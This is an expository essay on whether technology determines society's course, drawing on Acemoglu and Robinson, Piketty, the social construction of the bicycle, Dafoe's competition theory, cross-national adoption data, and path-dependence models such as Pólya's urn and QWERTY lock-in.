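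Mill treated causes as separate forces whose effects add up. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson think the causes also change one another. Institutions influence which technologies people develop, so a forecaster can't take the technology as a fixed starting point. In *The Rise and Decline of General Laws of Capitalism* (2015), they apply this argument to famous economic forecasts, including those of Karl Marx. Marx wrote in 1847 that "the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord" and the steam-mill gives you society with the industrial capitalist, an unusually pure statement of the dominance assumption.

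| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| David Ricardo, 1817: landowners will take a growing share of national income | Land's share in Britain soon began to fall, and from the 1870s real rents dropped for about sixty years |
| Marx: real wages will stagnate or, in a weaker version, workers' share of income will fall | British real wages were already rising as he wrote. Workers' share was under half in 1870 but later reached two-thirds |
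| Marx: the rate of profit will fall | It rose to about 25 per cent around 1870, then settled near 20 per cent until the First World War |
| Marx: a few firms will come to control industry | This happened in the United States until the 1890s, and then went into reverse |

Acemoglu and Robinson argue that each man took the trends of his own time for permanent laws. Rents rose rapidly in Ricardo's time, but in 1832 Parliament extended the vote, and in 1846 it repealed the Corn Laws, the tariffs that had kept out cheap foreign grain. Bread became cheaper and rents fell. In the United States, several companies held more than 70 per cent of their markets by the end of the 1890s. Public anger led to antitrust laws, and the government finished breaking up Standard Oil in 1911. Over the same period in Mexico, inequality kept rising under the dictator Porfirio Díaz until a revolution began in 1910.

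The forecasts did poorly, but that doesn't show that institutions alone decided the outcome. Acemoglu and Robinson themselves say that British wages rose partly because faster technical change increased the demand for labour. Marx might have predicted wages correctly if he'd had a better theory of technology, even without a theory of Parliament. Acemoglu and Robinson would answer that patents, secure property rights and new infrastructure helped cause the technical change.

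### Sweden, South Africa and Piketty

The paper's main target is a more recent forecast, made by the French economist Thomas Piketty in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2014). Piketty emphasised the gap between r, the rate of return on wealth, and g, the growth rate of the economy. If wealth earns 5 per cent a year and the economy grows by 1 per cent, an owner who reinvests a fifth of the return keeps pace with it, and one who reinvests more gets steadily richer relative to everyone else.

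Acemoglu and Robinson respond by comparing Sweden and South Africa. In both countries the top 1 per cent's share of national income was high in the early twentieth century, fell until the 1980s and then rose. The pattern was similar under Swedish social democracy and South African white minority rule, so the top share alone doesn't show how much these institutions mattered.

South Africa and Sweden differed greatly on other measures. South Africa's Native Land Act of 1913 allocated 93 per cent of the land to the white economy and 7 per cent to black people, who made up about 59 per cent of the population. White income per person rose from about 11 times black income in 1911 to about 14 times in 1970. In Sweden, inequality across all households fell along with the top share between 1965 and 1980.

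The two economists also explain the fall in the top income share differently for each country. South Africa's racial laws pushed up white workers' wages, which reduced industrialists' profits. Sweden raised its top tax rate from around 10 per cent in 1910 to 60 per cent by 1940, while union membership grew from around 10 per cent of the labour force during the First World War to over 50 per cent. Neither country suffered the destruction of capital during the world wars that Piketty had emphasised.

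The racial income gap is the best evidence here, because it is hard to think of a technology that would have produced it without the laws. The top 1 per cent's share is weaker evidence, because an explanation that attributes the same curve to apartheid in one country and to trade unions in another could probably be adapted to fit most curves. That share has also risen in almost all rich countries in recent decades, under quite varied institutions. Acemoglu and Robinson concede that globalisation, large corporations and technology that favours skilled workers probably contributed, though they think policy helped shape those forces too.

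Acemoglu and Robinson also compared the gap between r and g with the top 1 per cent's share of income in up to 28 countries, and found no consistent sign that a larger gap goes with more inequality. This may not be a fair test. Piketty (2016), in *Capital, Predistribution and Redistribution*, says the gap matters for inequality of wealth and has little to do with the recent rise in unequal pay. In his simulations, widening the gap from 2 to 3 percentage points raises the top 1 per cent's share of wealth from 20–30 per cent to 50–60 per cent. But Acemoglu and Robinson got similar results when they used capital's share of national income instead.

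Piketty also denies that the gap between r and g is his only or even his main forecasting tool. He writes that institutions and political shocks played a major role in the past and probably will again. The economist Daniel Kuehn, quoted in the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Afternoon Must-Read*, complains that Acemoglu and Robinson cut off a passage about the French Revolution just where Piketty was stressing institutions. If Piketty and Kuehn are right, the paper attacks a position Piketty doesn't hold. But then even the supposed determinist agrees that one can't deduce the distribution of wealth from r and g alone.

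Crooked Timber's *Piketty, in three parts* (2015) argues that Acemoglu and Robinson object only to Piketty's kind of simplicity, since they themselves explain vast stretches of history with game theory that an undergraduate could reproduce.

### How the bicycle got its characteristics

A deductive forecast starts from a property of the technology, but some sociologists deny that this property exists independently of society. In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker took a rule from the sociology of science, that researchers should explain true and false beliefs in the same way, and applied it to technology. Under this rule, a historian can't say that a design won because it worked, since people first had to agree on what counted as working.

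Their best-known case is the bicycle. In the 1870s the usual machine was the high-wheeler, or penny-farthing. It had no gears, so a bigger front wheel meant more speed, and wheels reached about 1.5 metres, according to IMechE's *Revolutions that freed the masses*. Riders often tipped over, and women couldn't ride it. The danger was part of the appeal for sporting young men. Several other designs existed in the late nineteenth century, and Rosen's *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* (1993) notes that all had an equal claim to the name "bicycle".

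The air-filled tyre shows how people settled on a design for the bicycle. John Dunlop offered it as a way to reduce vibration. *The Social Construction*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Missouri–St. Louis, records that few people liked it at first because it was ugly and hard to engineer, and that racing cyclists didn't care about vibration. Racers accepted the tyre when it turned out to be faster, so it succeeded for a reason Dunlop hadn't had in mind. After 1898 people took air tyres and the diamond-shaped frame for granted.

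An observer in 1880 who deduced the bicycle's social effects from its characteristics would have misjudged them, because the design was still changing. Riding the high-wheeler was a dangerous hobby for athletic young men. But in the 1880s manufacturers introduced the safety bicycle, with two wheels of equal size, and the public came to see cycling as an efficient way to commute, as British Online Archives' *From the archive cycling to equality* describes.

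The usual objection is that such studies favour cases in which the alternatives were close. Sociologists look for controversies because arguments leave records, and people argue longest when no design is clearly better. Physics also shaped the bicycle more than the theory suggests. Without gears, a fast bicycle needed a big wheel whatever its riders thought, and air tyres did make bicycles faster.

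A choice between designs may also matter much less to society than to manufacturers. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* (1998) attributes the victory of electric refrigerators over gas ones to the electric power industry's influence. Even if that is right, a gas refrigerator would also have kept food cold, and most households would have lived much the same way. The safety bicycle is a better example of a design choice that mattered to society, because its design changed who could ride.

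Klein and Kleinman (2002) make a different complaint in *The Social Construction of Technology*, that scholars in this tradition have written little about social structure. A study that follows the groups who argued over a design can easily miss people who had no say in it.

### Four kinds of choice

Design is only one point at which people can alter what a technology does to a society. Acemoglu and Robinson's history also contains examples of the others.

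Wages affect which machines are worth installing. Apartheid may have slowed the mechanisation of South Africa's gold mines. When the regime began to weaken in the 1970s and the racial wage gap narrowed, white businessmen quickly replaced workers with machines.

**Ownership.** In medieval Venice, people with little capital could enter partnerships for long-distance trade. The richest families gained control of the government, banned these partnerships and kept the trade for themselves, though nothing about ships or navigation required the change.

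Laws can limit how a technology is used. Britain's Factory Act of 1847 limited women and teenagers in textile mills to ten hours of work a day, although the machines could have run for longer.

**Distribution of the gains.** Until 1875, British law could compel workers to obey their employers and made it hard for them to leave. Repealing that law helped raise real wages without any change in the machinery.

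A country can lose control at one of these points and keep it at another. Barnett and colleagues argue that bans on very useful technologies fail. If they are right, governments have no real choice about whether to permit those technologies, but they may still be able to tax the owners. To deduce a society from its technology, a forecaster would also have to show that people have no effective choice about ownership or distribution.

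### Forecasts that change what they predict

People can also react to a forecast, so a prediction about society, unlike one about an eclipse, can change the behaviour it describes. In his classic account, *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the American sociologist Robert Merton described a sound bank that fails because its depositors hear a false rumour that it is failing and rush to withdraw their money.

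A forecast can also defeat itself, and Merton's example, from an essay of 1936, was Marx. Socialists spread the prediction that workers would grow poorer, this encouraged workers to form unions, and the unions slowed the process that Marx had predicted. If so, Marx's forecast failed partly because people believed it. (Predictions of ruinous air raids similarly influenced British policy in the 1930s, before any bombs fell.)

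Public forecasts are hard to get right when people react to them. Let p be the probability that a forecaster announces, and f(p) the probability of the event after people react to the announcement. The forecast is accurate only if f(p) = p. Suppose a disaster has a probability of 0.9 if nobody expects it, and warnings reduce this to f(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p. If a forecaster announces 0.9, the probability falls to 0.36, so the forecast is much too high. The only accurate announcement is about 0.56.

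Suppose a bank fails with probability 0.9 if the announced risk is above one half, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. An announcement of either 0.1 or 0.9 would be accurate, and the facts about the bank's loans don't determine which one comes true.

MIT Technology Review warns that belief in inevitable technology could be self-fulfilling, like a rumour that starts a bank run. If everyone thinks a trend is inescapable, nobody will bother to resist it. This is plausible for laws and investment, where people act partly on what they expect others to do. But belief isn't always enough. Keynes's essay predicting a fifteen-hour working week became famous, but working hours did not fall that far.

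In *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2025) gives a recent example of a warning that may have prevented some of the harm it predicted. Researchers showed early on that careless use of machine learning in decisions about people would discriminate against disadvantaged minorities. Lazar says the harm so far has been less severe than a reader of that research might have feared, and he credits the researchers for exposing the problem and proposing remedies. He may be right, but the harm would also have been less severe than feared if the researchers had exaggerated the danger. Deciding between these explanations would require comparing organisations that acted on the warnings with similar ones that ignored them, which Lazar does not do.

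### Saying what the outcome depends on

A serious weakness of the view that institutions decide the outcome is that "it depends" is compatible with every possible future. The view predicts nothing until someone specifies what the outcome depends on, in which direction and by how much. In *Resisting Deterministic Thinking*, the technology scholar danah boyd (2024) rejects determinism, but she also rejects the idea that any future is possible. She argues that a new technology makes some futures easier to reach and others harder.

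Acemoglu and Robinson trace influences from political institutions to economic ones, and from there to technology and inequality. They don't estimate the size of these influences or how likely an outcome is under each set of institutions, and they stress that chance and politics intervene. When apartheid ended in 1994, no one could have used their scheme to predict whether the top 1 per cent's share would rise or fall. It rose steeply, and they report that scholars still disagree about why. Because their theory could not have predicted that rise, it isn't ready, by Mill's test, to be used to predict the next case.

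Lazar tries to keep forecasting useful without claiming to know the overall result. He asks forecasters to work within a "technological horizon", the range of worlds that people can understand from what they already know about AI and the society that will use it. He wants them to pick a feature of the technology, describe the institutions it will meet, and say which harms or benefits become more likely.

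His main example is AI agents, which carry out complex tasks without direct supervision. Because a few large companies dominate the digital economy, he expects agents to concentrate power further, though he doesn't say this is bound to happen. He is describing a tendency in Mill's sense, and he states the condition it depends on. His account also suggests what to do, such as building agents that answer to their users instead of to the platforms. But he gives no probability, so a government that can deal with only three of ten such hazards would not know which three to choose.

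Lazar thinks this work is most urgent when a technology could spread quickly from the laboratory to the public. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI will generally spread that quickly. The method is harder to apply to an AI that would change every part of society, because writers could no longer treat existing institutions as fixed. Lazar accepts this but thinks such systems will probably resemble today's and come from the same companies, so people know enough to begin. He would rather see writers explain step by step how AI would change present institutions than imagine what society will look like ten years after it arrives.

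## The case that competition determines how far technology dominates

Some writers take a position between these two views. They think that how far a technology determines a society depends on how hard that society has to compete with others. *On Technological Determinism* (2015), by the political scientist Allan Dafoe, gives the fullest version of this argument. By 2025 Dafoe was working on AI safety and governance at Google DeepMind, and he went over the argument again that year in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice non-profit.

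Dafoe thought scholars had come to use "determinism" mainly as a term of abuse. He uses it for claims that put more emphasis on technology's power to shape society or to develop by its own logic, so one can be more or less of a determinist. Several different claims then qualify:

- **Technological politics.** People build their political aims into things. The straight boulevards of Paris helped cavalry reach riots quickly.
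- **Technological momentum.** Once people have sunk money and expertise into a system, it is hard to change. American cities that spread out around the car can't easily become dense and walkable.
- **Unintended consequences.** Inventions have effects that nobody foresaw, and societies drift from one to the next.
- **Long-run trends.** Over the centuries, transport gets faster, buildings get taller and societies use more energy, whatever particular people intend.

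Only the long-run trends give much support to forecasting by deduction. In technological politics, the designer's aims are part of the cause. With momentum, the outcome depends on what people happened to build first. Unintended consequences are by definition the ones that forecasters miss.

Dafoe also noticed that scholars' conclusions tend to depend on how closely they look at events. Those who reconstruct individual decisions, as Pinch and Bijker did for the bicycle, usually conclude that people and ideas decided the outcome. Those who compare whole centuries usually give technology more weight. He told 80,000 Hours that both can be right, and compared the dispute to an imaginary science of waves. Wind and thrown stones explain the ripples on the surface, but someone who notices that the water is highest when the Moon is overhead has also found a real pattern, even without knowing how the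 Moon moves the sea.

The comparison is only partly fair, because a sailor can check the tide twice a day but the world has only one history, and a pattern in it could easily be a coincidence. Dafoe therefore needed to explain what would push societies in the same direction.

### How competition forces adoption

The historian Lynn White wrote that a new device opens a door but doesn't compel anyone to enter. Dafoe's reply, as he put it to 80,000 Hours, is that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". His article calls this mechanism military-economic adaptationism. It works in four steps:

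1. Societies differ, so some adopt a new technology while others ignore it.
2. Those that put it to effective use gain wealth or military strength.
3. Their strength puts pressure on everyone else, and the others either copy them or lose resources to them.
4. The societies that remain resemble each other in whatever gave the advantage.

A technology can spread even if nobody wants its effects. Farming probably made the typical person less healthy for thousands of years, as Dafoe pointed out in the interview, but it spread anyway.

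The mechanism doesn't need constant war either, because governments can imagine a defeat and reform in time to avoid it, much as aircraft designers test wings in a wind tunnel instead of crashing planes. This makes the theory more plausible but also harder to test, which Dafoe accepts is a problem. A government that builds railways out of fear looks much like one that builds them out of national pride.

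In the earlier formula, competition changes how likely each set of institutions is. Forecasters can then be confident even though the technology doesn't dominate in the strict sense. A surviving state with different institutions would behave differently, but competition has made such states rare.

Two earlier writers held moderate views of this kind. The economist Robert Heilbroner thought that under capitalism an "economic force field" guides how people apply inventions. He said this is why we can say much more about the path of technical change in nineteenth-century America than in ancient China or Rome, in a passage quoted by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas in *No True Scotland*. Thomas Hughes, a historian of electric power, thought a system's age mattered more, because society shapes a young system, while an old one has enough money and trained staff behind it to shape society.

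Dafoe also took an example of competition from Hughes's work. Britain long relied on small local power stations, which Hughes thought suited its kind of democracy, and it moved to a national grid when war made their extra cost too great. Dafoe's article dates this pressure to the First World War, but in the 80,000 Hours interview he dated it to the Second. The earlier date fits better, since Parliament legislated for a national grid in 1926. Local authorities lost some control over electricity, but Britain remained a parliamentary democracy.

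### When deduction should work

If the theory is right, a forecaster can judge in advance how far to trust a deduction from a technology's characteristics. Deduction should work best when the technology gives a large advantage quickly and strong rivals nearby punish anyone who refuses it. It should work badly when a substitute does the same job or when rivals can agree to abstain. Barnett and colleagues rely on much the same conditions when they argue that people can't refuse a technology with quick, overwhelming advantages.

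Competition puts less pressure on a country that falls behind slowly, because it has time to change its policy. Ding and Dafoe (2023) argue in *Engines of power* that the most profound military effects come from general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer. These effects are broad but slow to arrive, and they come partly through the wider economy. So even a technology that eventually decides wars may put little pressure on a government for decades.

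The theory also predicts that societies will converge only on what helps them compete. In 1940 the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union all had tanks, aircraft and large steel industries, but their laws, cultures and property systems differed greatly. A determinist could reply that competition needed more time, and point out that the victors oversaw new constitutions in Japan and West Germany after 1945 and that the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. But these changes took half a century, and China has since become a leading industrial power under one-party rule.

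Competition may also be weaker than it used to be. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe for 80,000 Hours, objected that Britain has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, and doesn't choose its housing policy out of fear of a French invasion. Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined a lot, though he thinks the fear of losing ground to an adversary still strongly influences domestic politics. On this theory, a forecast about missiles deserves more trust than one about housing or about working hours, which Keynes predicted wrongly.

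### War and the growth of states

In *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (2022), Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues tested rival explanations of how human societies grew from groups of hundreds or a few thousand into states of many millions. They used Seshat, a databank that records more than 100 characteristics of past societies. Their sample covered 373 societies in 35 parts of the world, from 9600 BCE to 1900 CE. They measured complexity by the size of a society, the number of levels in its hierarchies, and how specialised its government was.

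They then tested models using more than 100,000 combinations of 17 possible causes. Each model predicted a society's complexity from its condition a century earlier, so that causes came before effects. They penalised models for each extra variable, because otherwise the largest would have fitted best simply by having more parameters to adjust.

Farming and war predicted all three measures. The farming predictors were how productive agriculture was and how long people had practised it. For war, the best predictor was the joint spread of iron and cavalry, and the range of weapons and defences in use had an additional effect. The analysis did not support the other explanations, which included irrigation, markets, class divisions and belief in gods who punish wrongdoing.

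This fits Dafoe's mechanism, but the measure of war is itself a list of technologies. Turchin and colleagues argue that people invest in expensive armour and defences when their neighbours threaten them, and they report a correlation of more than 0.9 between military technology and a separate measure of warfare. Because the two are so closely correlated, it is hard to tell which led to large states. Technology would deserve more of the credit if better weapons made large states possible, and competition would deserve more if fear of the neighbours produced both the weapons and the states.

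Iron raises a similar difficulty because it improved farm tools as well as weapons. It also spread alongside cavalry, and *Rise of the war machines*, an earlier paper from the same project, notes that this makes their separate effects hard to estimate. Neither was necessary for a large empire, since the Incas ruled millions of people without iron weapons or horses.

Evidence about early societies is patchy, so Seshat's researchers have to decide how to treat the gaps. In 2021 Whitehouse, Turchin and their co-authors retracted an earlier Seshat paper from *Nature* after critics showed that its conclusion depended on treating missing evidence of moralising gods as evidence that a society had none. The 2022 study instead filled its gaps with several sets of plausible values, which is a better method but still relies on the known cases being a fair guide to the unknown ones.

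There are few independent checks. *The two types of society* grouped the Seshat societies using a different statistical method and largely reproduced earlier findings that they fall into a limited number of forms. That makes a statistical accident less likely, but it can't reveal errors in the Seshat records. A review of the field, *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, found eight quantitative studies of social complexity, six of which used Seshat.

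Even if the data are sound, the results cover only the size and administration of societies. A society could score highly on all three measures whether or not it kept slaves, and whether nobles, temples or peasants owned the land.

### Rivalry and adoption since 1820

More direct evidence about competition comes from Milner and Solstad's *Technological Change and the International System*, which examines why many countries adopt many technologies quickly in some periods and slowly in others. They argue that established firms threatened by a new technology lobby their governments against it. A government that feels safe may give in, but one that fears its neighbours has more reason to resist.

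In their model, the government chooses a level of support for a technology, s, between 0 and 1. Firms reward the government for low support, and consumers reward it for high support. With probability p, the country then gets into a dispute with a state whose strength lies between −γ and γ. If the two states are closely matched, both escalate. Otherwise, the weaker one backs down. The competitiveness of the international system is τ = p/γ, which is high when disputes are likely and states are similar in strength. Under those conditions, a little extra technology is more likely to change the result of a dispute.

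The government ends up choosing the s that makes this sum as large as possible:

3V(s, τ) + F(s) + C(s)

Here V is the expected result of disputes, F is the technology's effect on firms and C is its effect on consumers. V counts three times because the government, firms and consumers all suffer if the country loses.

To illustrate with invented numbers, let V = τs, F = −4s² and C = s. The sum is largest when s = (1 + 3τ)/8. If τ is 0.2, the government chooses a support level of 0.2, and if τ is 1, it chooses 0.5. The technology and its effects on firms and consumers are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from danger abroad.

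Milner and Solstad tested the idea on 20 technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. They measured how concentrated power was among states, on an index from 0 (all states equal) to 1 (one state has all the power). As they expected, adoption was faster when power was more evenly spread. When the index fell from its average of 0.28 to 0.24, the typical technology spread by 5.6 per cent a year instead of 4.26 per cent. Changes in the index also tended to come before changes in adoption. In a case study of Sweden's first railways, Milner and Solstad found that growing international competition led politicians to change their policies.

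The main analysis has more than 80,000 observations, but the index has only 188 yearly values because every country faces the same distribution of power in a given year. Neighbouring years are also much alike, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. The largest spikes in the index also came after major wars, when much else had changed.

Milner and Solstad's evidence also allows institutions a large role. They cite an estimate that lobbying accounts for half the observed variation in how technologies spread, and they find that countries adopt technology faster as they become more democratic. They also suggest that a few dominant states can agree to hold a technology back, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear technology. Their study measures how many tractors a country had per person, not what happened to the farm workers the tractors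 replaced.

### Japan and the gun

Dafoe's main historical case is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed from 1603 to 1868. Japan had guns and cannon when the period began. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that the shogunate gathered the gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until people forgot how. Giving up guns suited a society with the samurai at the top. In 1853, Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon and promised to return with more ships. Within fifteen years the shogunate had fallen, and Japan's new rulers set out to learn everything they could about Western industry.

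Historians dispute the first half of this story, which Noel Perrin made famous in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). Later work by David Howell and others shows that guns remained common in the countryside, where farmers used them against boar and deer. Japan did make fewer guns for war and did little to improve them, but the shoguns had ended more than a century of civil war, so Japan had much less need for them.

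The corrected story is a poor example of a society refusing a technology, but it still supports Dafoe's theory. Japan had peace at home and was surrounded by sea, and its weapons stagnated. When a stronger power arrived, Japan rearmed within a generation. Wiblin said in the interview that a country on the Asian steppe would have had far less freedom. However, Dafoe picked the case because it is unusually clear, and he admits that few others are.

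He describes Japan's choice as "time limited", but it lasted about 250 years. Someone who predicted in 1603 that Japan would eventually have to match foreign weapons would have been right, but about ten generations would have lived and died before it happened. After Perry's ships made Japan open its ports, its new government built railways, steelworks and a conscript army. It did not copy everything, however, and the constitution of 1889 left sovereignty with the emperor rather than creating a republic.

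### Societies that took other paths

Maas has collected examples of societies whose technology developed in unexpected ways. In *No True Scotland* he mentions Cahokia, a Native American city near the Mississippi that dominated its region without a writing system. Farmers living close to subsistence in Neolithic Britain built Silbury Hill, an artificial mound about as old as the pyramids of Giza. Other peoples settled in one place without farming, and some built large stone fish traps.

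Maas mainly objects to how determinists dismiss such cases. If they say that these weren't real technological civilisations, or that their inventions were dead ends, no example can count against their view. He thinks arguments from competition often suffer from survivorship bias, because anyone who looks only at the winners will find that they had the traits needed to win.

The losers may also have left little behind. In the second century CE, the Kushans built wooden towers 400 to 700 feet high in what is now Peshawar, taller than almost anything in Rome, and fires started by lightning destroyed them completely. This also limits Seshat, since a databank can include only what left some trace.

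Still, several of these examples are compatible with Dafoe's theory, which predicts variety where rivals are weak or distant. Cahokia had no literate neighbour to compete with. *No True Scotland* also gives some examples that count against the theory, in which rivals were close and the side with less technology did well. Peoples without central bureaucracies prospered beside empires and sometimes outlasted them. Around 1200 BCE, seaborne raiders known as the Sea Peoples attacked richer and more advanced states around the eastern Mediterranean. Several of those states fell, though historians disagree about how much the raiders contributed.

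Maas grants that farming states tended to defeat or absorb the herding peoples around them. A list of striking exceptions doesn't show whether exceptions are common enough to make competition a poor guide. To find out, someone would have to count how often the less advanced neighbour survived, and for how long.

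## When an endpoint does not depend on the path taken

A forecaster who deduces an endpoint can admit that wars, bans and accidents will happen on the way, as long as their effects eventually wear off. Writers who emphasise institutions think some early events have lasting effects. Economists call a process path-dependent when its later states, or its endpoint, depend on early events as well as on the rules it follows. Two models simple enough to work through by hand show how much processes can differ in how far they depend on early events.

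### Two regimes

Suppose a society always lives under one of two regimes, A or B. In each decade, a society under A moves to B with probability 0.2, and a society under B moves back to A with probability 0.1. If a is the probability that it is under A in one decade, the probability for the next decade is

0.8a + 0.1(1 − a) = 0.1 + 0.7a

If a is the probability that a society is in a particular state, and each decade that probability changes from a to 0.1 + 0.7a, it stops changing when a = 0.1 + 0.7a, which gives a = 1/3. Any gap between a and 1/3 shrinks by 30 per cent a decade, so the probability approaches one third whatever state the society started in.

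| Decades elapsed | Chance of being under A, if it began in A | Chance of being under A, if it began in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 80% | 10% |
| 2 | 66% | 17% |
| 5 | 45% | 28% |
| 10 | 35% | 32% |
| 20 | 33% | 33% |

The starting point still changes the probability of regime A by 17 percentage points after fifty years, though it makes no visible difference after two centuries. Even a forecaster who knows the long run exactly therefore needs to know some history to predict the intermediate outcome. The society never settles in either regime, so the long-run forecast is only that A has one chance in three in any distant decade.

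The speed of convergence also matters. If the two probabilities were 0.02 and 0.01, the long-run chance of A would still be one third. But after five decades, the chance of being in A would be 91 per cent for a society that began there and 5 per cent for one that began in B, and the gap would take nearly a thousand years to fall below five percentage points.

The model illustrates a general result called the Ergodic Theorem. Scott Page's *Path Dependence* (2006) states that a process has a single long-run distribution of outcomes if it has a finite number of possible states, the rules for moving between them stay the same, and it can get from any state to any other. Much of what happens in such a process can still depend on earlier events. Page's example is the settlement of the American West. Where people moved in 1849 affected which regions grew in 1852, but he thinks people would eventually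 have gone from Ohio to California even without the gold strike.

The condition that the rules stay fixed is doubtful for a transformative technology, which may change them. If a new invention cut the chance of leaving A from 0.2 to 0.05, the long-run chance of being under A would double to two thirds (0.1/0.15). Competition between countries could also shift these probabilities by making some regimes harder to keep. A forecaster who estimated the probabilities from earlier centuries would predict the wrong endpoint, even though the endpoint still didn't depend on where the society began.

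### Pólya's urn

The second model is named after the mathematician George Pólya. An urn holds one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely.

After two draws, the urn holds three reds and one blue with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. It holds three blues and one red with the same probability, and two of each with the remaining 1/3. After three draws there are four possible mixtures, each with probability 1/4, and after any number of draws every possible mixture is equally likely. As the urn fills up, each new ball changes the proportions less, so the share of red settles towards a fixed value, but that value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone who knows the rules perfectly can say only that the final share has a 10 per cent chance of lying in any given interval of width 0.1, such as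 0.2 to 0.3.

The Ergodic Theorem does not apply here because the number of possible mixtures is unlimited. Drawing a red ball first raises the expected final share of red to two thirds.

In the regime model, the present regime is therefore a good guide to the next decade but useless for predicting the distant future. In the urn model, observation does help to predict the long-run outcome. A forecast of the final share is useless at the start, but after 100 draws an observer can predict it to within about ten percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence.

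A small change to the rules makes the urn predictable. If each drawn ball goes back with one of the other colour, whichever colour is ahead tends to lose ground, and each colour's share always approaches one half. Page suggests that politics sometimes works like this, because one side's victories can lead its opponents to organise. So a forecaster needs to know whether an early success makes further successes more likely or provokes resistance.

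### Why one technology takes the whole market

Many technologies become more useful as more people adopt them, which economists call increasing returns. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), an early version of his well-known 1989 article, W. Brian Arthur modeled how this affects competition. Equal numbers of two types of buyer arrive in random order. One type naturally prefers technology A and the other prefers B, but each technology also becomes more valuable as it gains users.

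Suppose, with invented numbers, that buyers abandon their favourite once the other technology is four users ahead. Each new buyer moves the lead up or down by one, like a running count of heads minus tails, until one technology is four ahead. From then on, every buyer chooses the leader. The lead reaches four after 16 buyers on average, and each technology has an even chance of winning. If returns diminished instead, buyers would switch to whichever technology was behind, and the market would always end up evenly divided.

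An observer who knows every buyer's preferences can thus predict that one technology will take the whole market, but not which one. Arthur also concluded that small taxes or subsidies do nothing once the market has locked in, because the leader's advantage keeps growing. In the example above, paying a few of the first buyers to switch could have decided the result.

Increasing returns don't always make the winner unpredictable. Arthur thought that petrol cars beat steam cars because of a small, temporary lead between 1896 and 1898, and that steam cars might have been as good or better with equal development. Page thinks petrol would probably win almost every time if history could run again, because most Americans lived in the country and petrol was easy to carry to a farm. His argument works well against electric cars but less well against steam cars, which also burned liquid fuel.

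### The keyboard

The most famous supposed case of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) traces it to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who rearranged the letters of his typewriter around 1870 to stop the typebars from jamming. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rivals with other layouts were appearing. Then touch typing arrived, and its first users learned it on QWERTY. Typists wanted to learn the layout most offices had, and offices wanted the layout most typists knew. Manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, but typists could not easily retrain, so between 1895 and 1905 the main rival firms began to offer QWERTY too.

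David compared this to a stronger version of Pólya's urn, in which one colour's share eventually reaches 100 per cent. That happens, for instance, if the chance of drawing a colour is proportional to the square of its number of balls. If the first ball drawn is red, the chance that the second is also red is 4/5, instead of 2/3 in the standard urn. If reds keep coming, the chance of another rises to 9/10, then 16/17. The product of the whole series is about 0.54, so more than half the time the first colour drawn is the only one ever drawn.

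He also claimed that the industry had standardised on "the wrong system". He cited wartime US Navy experiments in which typists retrained on a layout patented by August Dvorak gained enough speed to repay the cost of retraining within ten days. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), and repeated their reasons for a general audience in *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996). In the Navy study, 14 typists became 75 per cent faster on Dvorak's layout and 18 others became 28 per cent faster on QWERTY, but the study calculated the two groups' speeds differently, which favoured Dvorak's layout. According to a later researcher, Dvorak ran the experiment.

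That researcher, Earle Strong, ran a more careful test for the US government in the 1950s. Ten typists practiced Dvorak's layout for four hours a day and needed well over 25 days to regain their old speeds. After that they improved more slowly than ten matched typists who had stayed with QWERTY. This is good evidence against retraining experienced typists but weaker evidence about which layout a beginner should learn. It fits David's argument, since he thought the cost of retraining had kept QWERTY in place. But Liebowitz and Margolis also cite studies of hand and finger movements that found differences of only a few percentage points between the layouts, so any loss from QWERTY is probably small.

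Sholes had good reason to choose the QWERTY layout in the 1870s. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, report that typing the text of Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi* would have risked jamming neighbouring typebars 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout. But David points out that by the 1890s, when the industry standardised on QWERTY, better typewriters were removing the jamming problem. People still use the layout on machines that don't have that problem.

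### How much inefficiency matters to a forecaster

Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, separate three claims that people often confuse. The weakest is that an early choice had lasting effects, which may have been harmless. A stronger claim is that the choice turned out badly, though nobody could have known at the time. The strongest is that people made or kept a bad choice when they knew enough to do better and had a workable way to do it. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the first two are common and doubt the third.

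Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that markets get stuck with an inferior technology, because anyone who knows of a better one can make money by getting people to adopt it. In a numerical example of Arthur's, technology A pays more to the first users and technology B pays more once there are many. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that, with 100 expected users, an owner of B could profitably spend up to 2,090 on attracting them, while an owner of A could spend only 1,450. In a real case, Sony's Betamax video recorder had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years, but VHS outsold it within months of launching there because its tapes ran for longer. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan also ran experimental markets and never saw one stay with an inferior product, according to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), though a laboratory can't easily reproduce a skill that took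 people years to learn.

These are good reasons to expect costly mistakes to be rarer than David suggested. They do much less to support deductive forecasting, which fails even if only the weakest claim is true. If several layouts are about equally good, nobody in 1870 could have deduced which one people would use in 2026, however much they knew about hands and letters.

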